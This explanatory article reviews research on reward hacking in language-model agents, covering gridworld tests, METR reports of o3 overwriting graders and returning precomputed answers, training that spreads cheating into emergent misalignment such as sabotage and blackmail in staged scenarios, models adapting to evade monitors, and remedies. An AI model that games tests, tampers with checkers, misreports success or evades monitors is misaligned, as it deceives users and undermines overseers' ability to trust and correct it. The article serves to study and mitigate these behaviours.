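A language-model agent can read every observation and plan sensible moves but still leave the task undone if another behaviour scores just as well. For example, agents that write software can change the tests that check their work. The boat-steering agent in CoastRunners similarly circled for points instead of finishing the race, but unlike that agent, a language model can often explain what the designers wanted.

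### A boat race in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, for language models. The model sees a grid of text characters and replies with up, down, left or right. Some of the worlds keep two scores. The agent receives a visible score, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. Three of them work as follows:

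- *Boat Race*: The visible score rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The hidden score reflects its progress around the track.
- *Absent Supervisor*: A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden score always includes the penalty for this, but the visible score includes it only when a supervisor is present.
- *Tomato Watering*: The agent should water plants, but it can use a bucket to make all the plants look watered.

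Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models that had no training on these grids. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off, even after this back-and-forth movement had appeared in its reasoning. In Tomato Watering, its visible score was 13.3 and its hidden score was 3.4. In Absent Supervisor, all four models tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was there.

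The prompt described the possible moves but not the goal, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length, scored 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the unclear task isn't the main problem, but stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models.

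An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another world, the agent should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 there because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### Locking in early

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible score. The table shows the two larger sizes. The figures after training are approximate. The 7B result for Absent Supervisor comes from two of three runs, and the 14B runs stopped before training had fully levelled off.

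| Task and model | Visible score, before → after | Hidden score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

The gap between the scores appeared only after training. The hidden score rose in these four cases because the untrained models were close to the worst possible result, although the paper's introduction says that training fails to improve that score.

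The paper attributes the gap to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so its early rollouts already contain the shortcut. Because the shortcut scores better than the more variable attempts in the same group, GRPO reinforces it, and the model soon stops trying anything else.

Several attempts to make the models explore more had little effect:

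- GiGPO, a method that compares individual actions taken from the same state, led to the same behaviour as GRPO in the two worlds where the researchers compared them.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference there either.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the strategies unchanged, and one of 0.1 made the model write nonsense.

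Poor exploration convincingly explains the smaller models' behavior in a third environment, Island Navigation. They learned to walk into the water, which ended the attempt and avoided the small penalty for each further step. Reaching the goal would have scored far more, and one 14B run learned to reach it.

It explains Absent Supervisor less well. When the supervisor is away, the short path earns more visible reward, so an agent that had tried the long path would still have a reason to avoid it. The 14B model's visible score of 40 was already about the maximum. The problem there is the reward, and none of the attempted fixes changed it.

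Boat Race falls in between. The untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged a visible score of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got by moving back and forth. The untrained model's near-perfect hidden score suggests that 24 is close to the best possible visible score. If so, an agent would gain almost no visible reward by switching to laps.

### Passing the test without writing the program

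When tests check an agent's code, the agent can *special-case* them by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, without solving the general problem. If it can access the right files, it may also be able to alter the tests or copy a stored answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of agents scoring without doing the task. METR is an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. In one task, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. In another task, o3 replaced the grader with one that always reported success.

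An early version of o3 did something like this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because agents can see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. The true rates may be higher, since METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

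Many of these cases weren't misunderstandings. METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Changing the instructions also had little effect on one task. A table reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts with the original prompt. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked o3 not to reward hack and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance.

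Later measurements vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero cites two much higher figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

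The MirrorCode figure counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, while Cursor's figure is a share of successes and depends on the reviewing model's judgement. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor generally found that they did, except among GPT models, while another benchmark found that they cheated less.

Agents also mislead people in real use. Rogero cites an August 2026 analysis in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

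### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating can make a measurement of ability almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how one counts the attempts in which it cheated.

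| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose an agent attempts five long tasks, solves one, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if only the two honest attempts count. The few long tasks have a large influence on the estimate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

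METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If later models seemed to cheat much less, METR would want to know whether they had stopped or had learned to avoid detection. In August 2026, METR reported that a group of OpenAI agents had gone far outside their assigned task, apparently in large part to learn how their scorer worked.

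### Does training produce the cheating?

METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in an evaluation, and infers that they learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. Tests of finished models can't confirm this directly, and only the developers can check it for a commercial model. The inference fits results from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where DeepSeek-V3 cheated at a rate of 0.6%, far below the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. But the two models may differ in other ways.

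Controlled experiments provide better evidence. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt named the function that would test the program, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it used the loophole to pass with an incorrect program about 79% of the time. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole did so about 0% of the time.

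A very rare behaviour can grow this fast because GRPO rewards success relative to the group. At a rate of 0.09%, an attempt appears in a batch of 256 answers about once every four or five steps. If the hack succeeds and the other 15 answers in its group fail, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Every success makes the next one more likely, and the hack became common after 80 to 100 steps.

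Training in environments with loopholes can also make a model cheat on different problems. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, in coding environments with loopholes. Its pass rate rose from 3% to 38% on a separate set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating.

Models can also learn to cheat from training examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models a mathematics puzzle and the program that checks it, and let them either solve the puzzle or tamper with the checker. Models learned to tamper when just 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of supervised training showed it. Reinforcement learning then made tampering more common and extended it to other kinds of task.

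Models don't always learn to cheat when loopholes exist. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating rose five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the problem that contained errors but passed weak tests.

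This seems to contradict the result for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Qwen3-4B could use the same easy loophole in every problem, so finding it once helped on all the others. With 26 loopholes, some hard to find, a discovery on one problem may not help on the next.

How often an agent cheats also depends on the model. EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, two of them, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen had apparently learned how to cheat without becoming much more likely to do so unprompted. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that hacking depends on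 how training unfolds as well as on flaws in the reward.

### What else does a model learn?

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. Rogero adds that later training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

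One explanation is that cheating is associated with other kinds of dishonesty in human-written text, so training that reinforces cheating also reinforces them.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows the effects of cheating but not how easily a model discovers it. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

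The researchers then tested the models in invented situations. In one, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, an AI could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI models. Misbehaviour rose as the models began to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. Models trained on a repaired version of the same problems also misbehaved less.

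The problems, hints and staged situations were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training. It also doesn't show that every small cheat has wider effects, because the models cheated almost constantly by the end.

### Repairing the tests

Removing a loophole takes away the reward for using it. In the two cleanest comparisons, both described above, Qwen3-4B almost never cheated after training without the loophole, and Llama models trained on repaired problems misbehaved less in other ways.

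Real training environments contain loopholes that nobody planted, so developers have to find them first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a repair process for coding tasks:

1. Remove leaked solutions, such as files left over from building the correct version of a program, and restrict network access.
2. Let a separate agent search each environment for ways to cheat.
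3. Use what it finds to improve the cleaning and the access rules.
4. Run the agent again on the repaired environments, and repeat until it finds no exploit in any of them.

The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. But the report does not give the rate of cheating before and after the repairs, and the search is limited by the agent's ability, so a more capable model might later find other exploits. Agents may also keep looking for a way around a repair. According to Rogero, when developers of a Qwen coding model blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that stores program code, agents tried other commands.

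### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

When developers can't remove every loophole, they can use a *monitor*, a program or model that flags suspicious answers during training. They can then either subtract a penalty from each flagged answer's reward or leave the answer out of the update. *Steering RL Training* compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, with three runs for each combination. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values.

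| Monitor | Penalty | Discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Exact check made wrong 10% of the time | 15% on average, with one run that learned to cheat | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Cheating largely suppressed | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

When the check was exact, both approaches also produced models that programmed better than models trained without the loophole. The researchers don't know why. Less accurate monitors reduced programming ability, especially when they triggered penalties, because the model lost reward for some honest answers.

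Discarding answers that cheat gives the model no reason to avoid cheating. It also left in place correct answers that replaced the test function anyway, which still earned full reward because they didn't count as hacks. These answers became more common during training, and cheating slowly increased with them.

A penalty for detected hacks works only if it is large enough. Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 1 and the monitor catches 90% of hacks. A hack then earns 0.1 on average. If the model solves 30% of problems honestly, that is below its average reward, so training discourages hacks, but if it solves only 5%, a hack earns more than average and training reinforces it. A penalty of 2 would reduce the average reward for a hack to −0.8, but it would also double the penalty for honest answers flagged by mistake.

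A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the monitor. In the runs where cheating spread, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, and the researchers saw signs that the models had adapted to them. There were too few such runs to establish the cause. METR warns of the same risk and cites earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned to evade it. It prefers to use the monitor to find a loophole and then fix the scoring program, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

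*Steering RL Training* used one kind of loophole and a small model that didn't reason before answering. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors on two more tasks, including a medical chat in which the model can gain reward by flattering the user.

Another approach, which needs no monitor, tries to keep the model from changing how it represents the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. In three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating rates of up to 100%, the rate with the penalty stayed below 3% and accuracy was as good or better.

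### Can good character or permission to cheat help?

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, to test whether this would keep it from learning to cheat. When they later trained it on coding tasks with loopholes, it still learned to cheat. Continuing to reward it for following the rules did not change how much it cheated. Compared with the ordinary model, it cheated less on short writing tasks unlike its training tasks, but monitors caught a smaller share of its cheating on programming tasks.

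In *inoculation prompting*, developers instead add a prompt during training that says cheating is acceptable in this case, then remove it afterwards. A model that cheats with permission is following an instruction, so training should no longer reinforce breaking rules in general.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models trained with such prompts cheated nearly every time but scored about as low on wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Permission to cheat seems to work only when it is part of the prompt. The researchers also trained a model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. This model then described hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it scored higher on wider misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models without the extra training (0.25 to 0.36).

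Other results for inoculation prompting are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. A separate Anthropic study found that an effective prompt may be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

*Steering RL Training* tested whether models would stop cheating once the inoculation prompt was removed. Models from some runs cheated at low rates, while those from others had almost fully learned to cheat. The prompt that best prevented this learning also reduced programming ability the most. Even when inoculation prompting prevents wider misbehaviour, the model may still give users programs that pass the tests but don't work.
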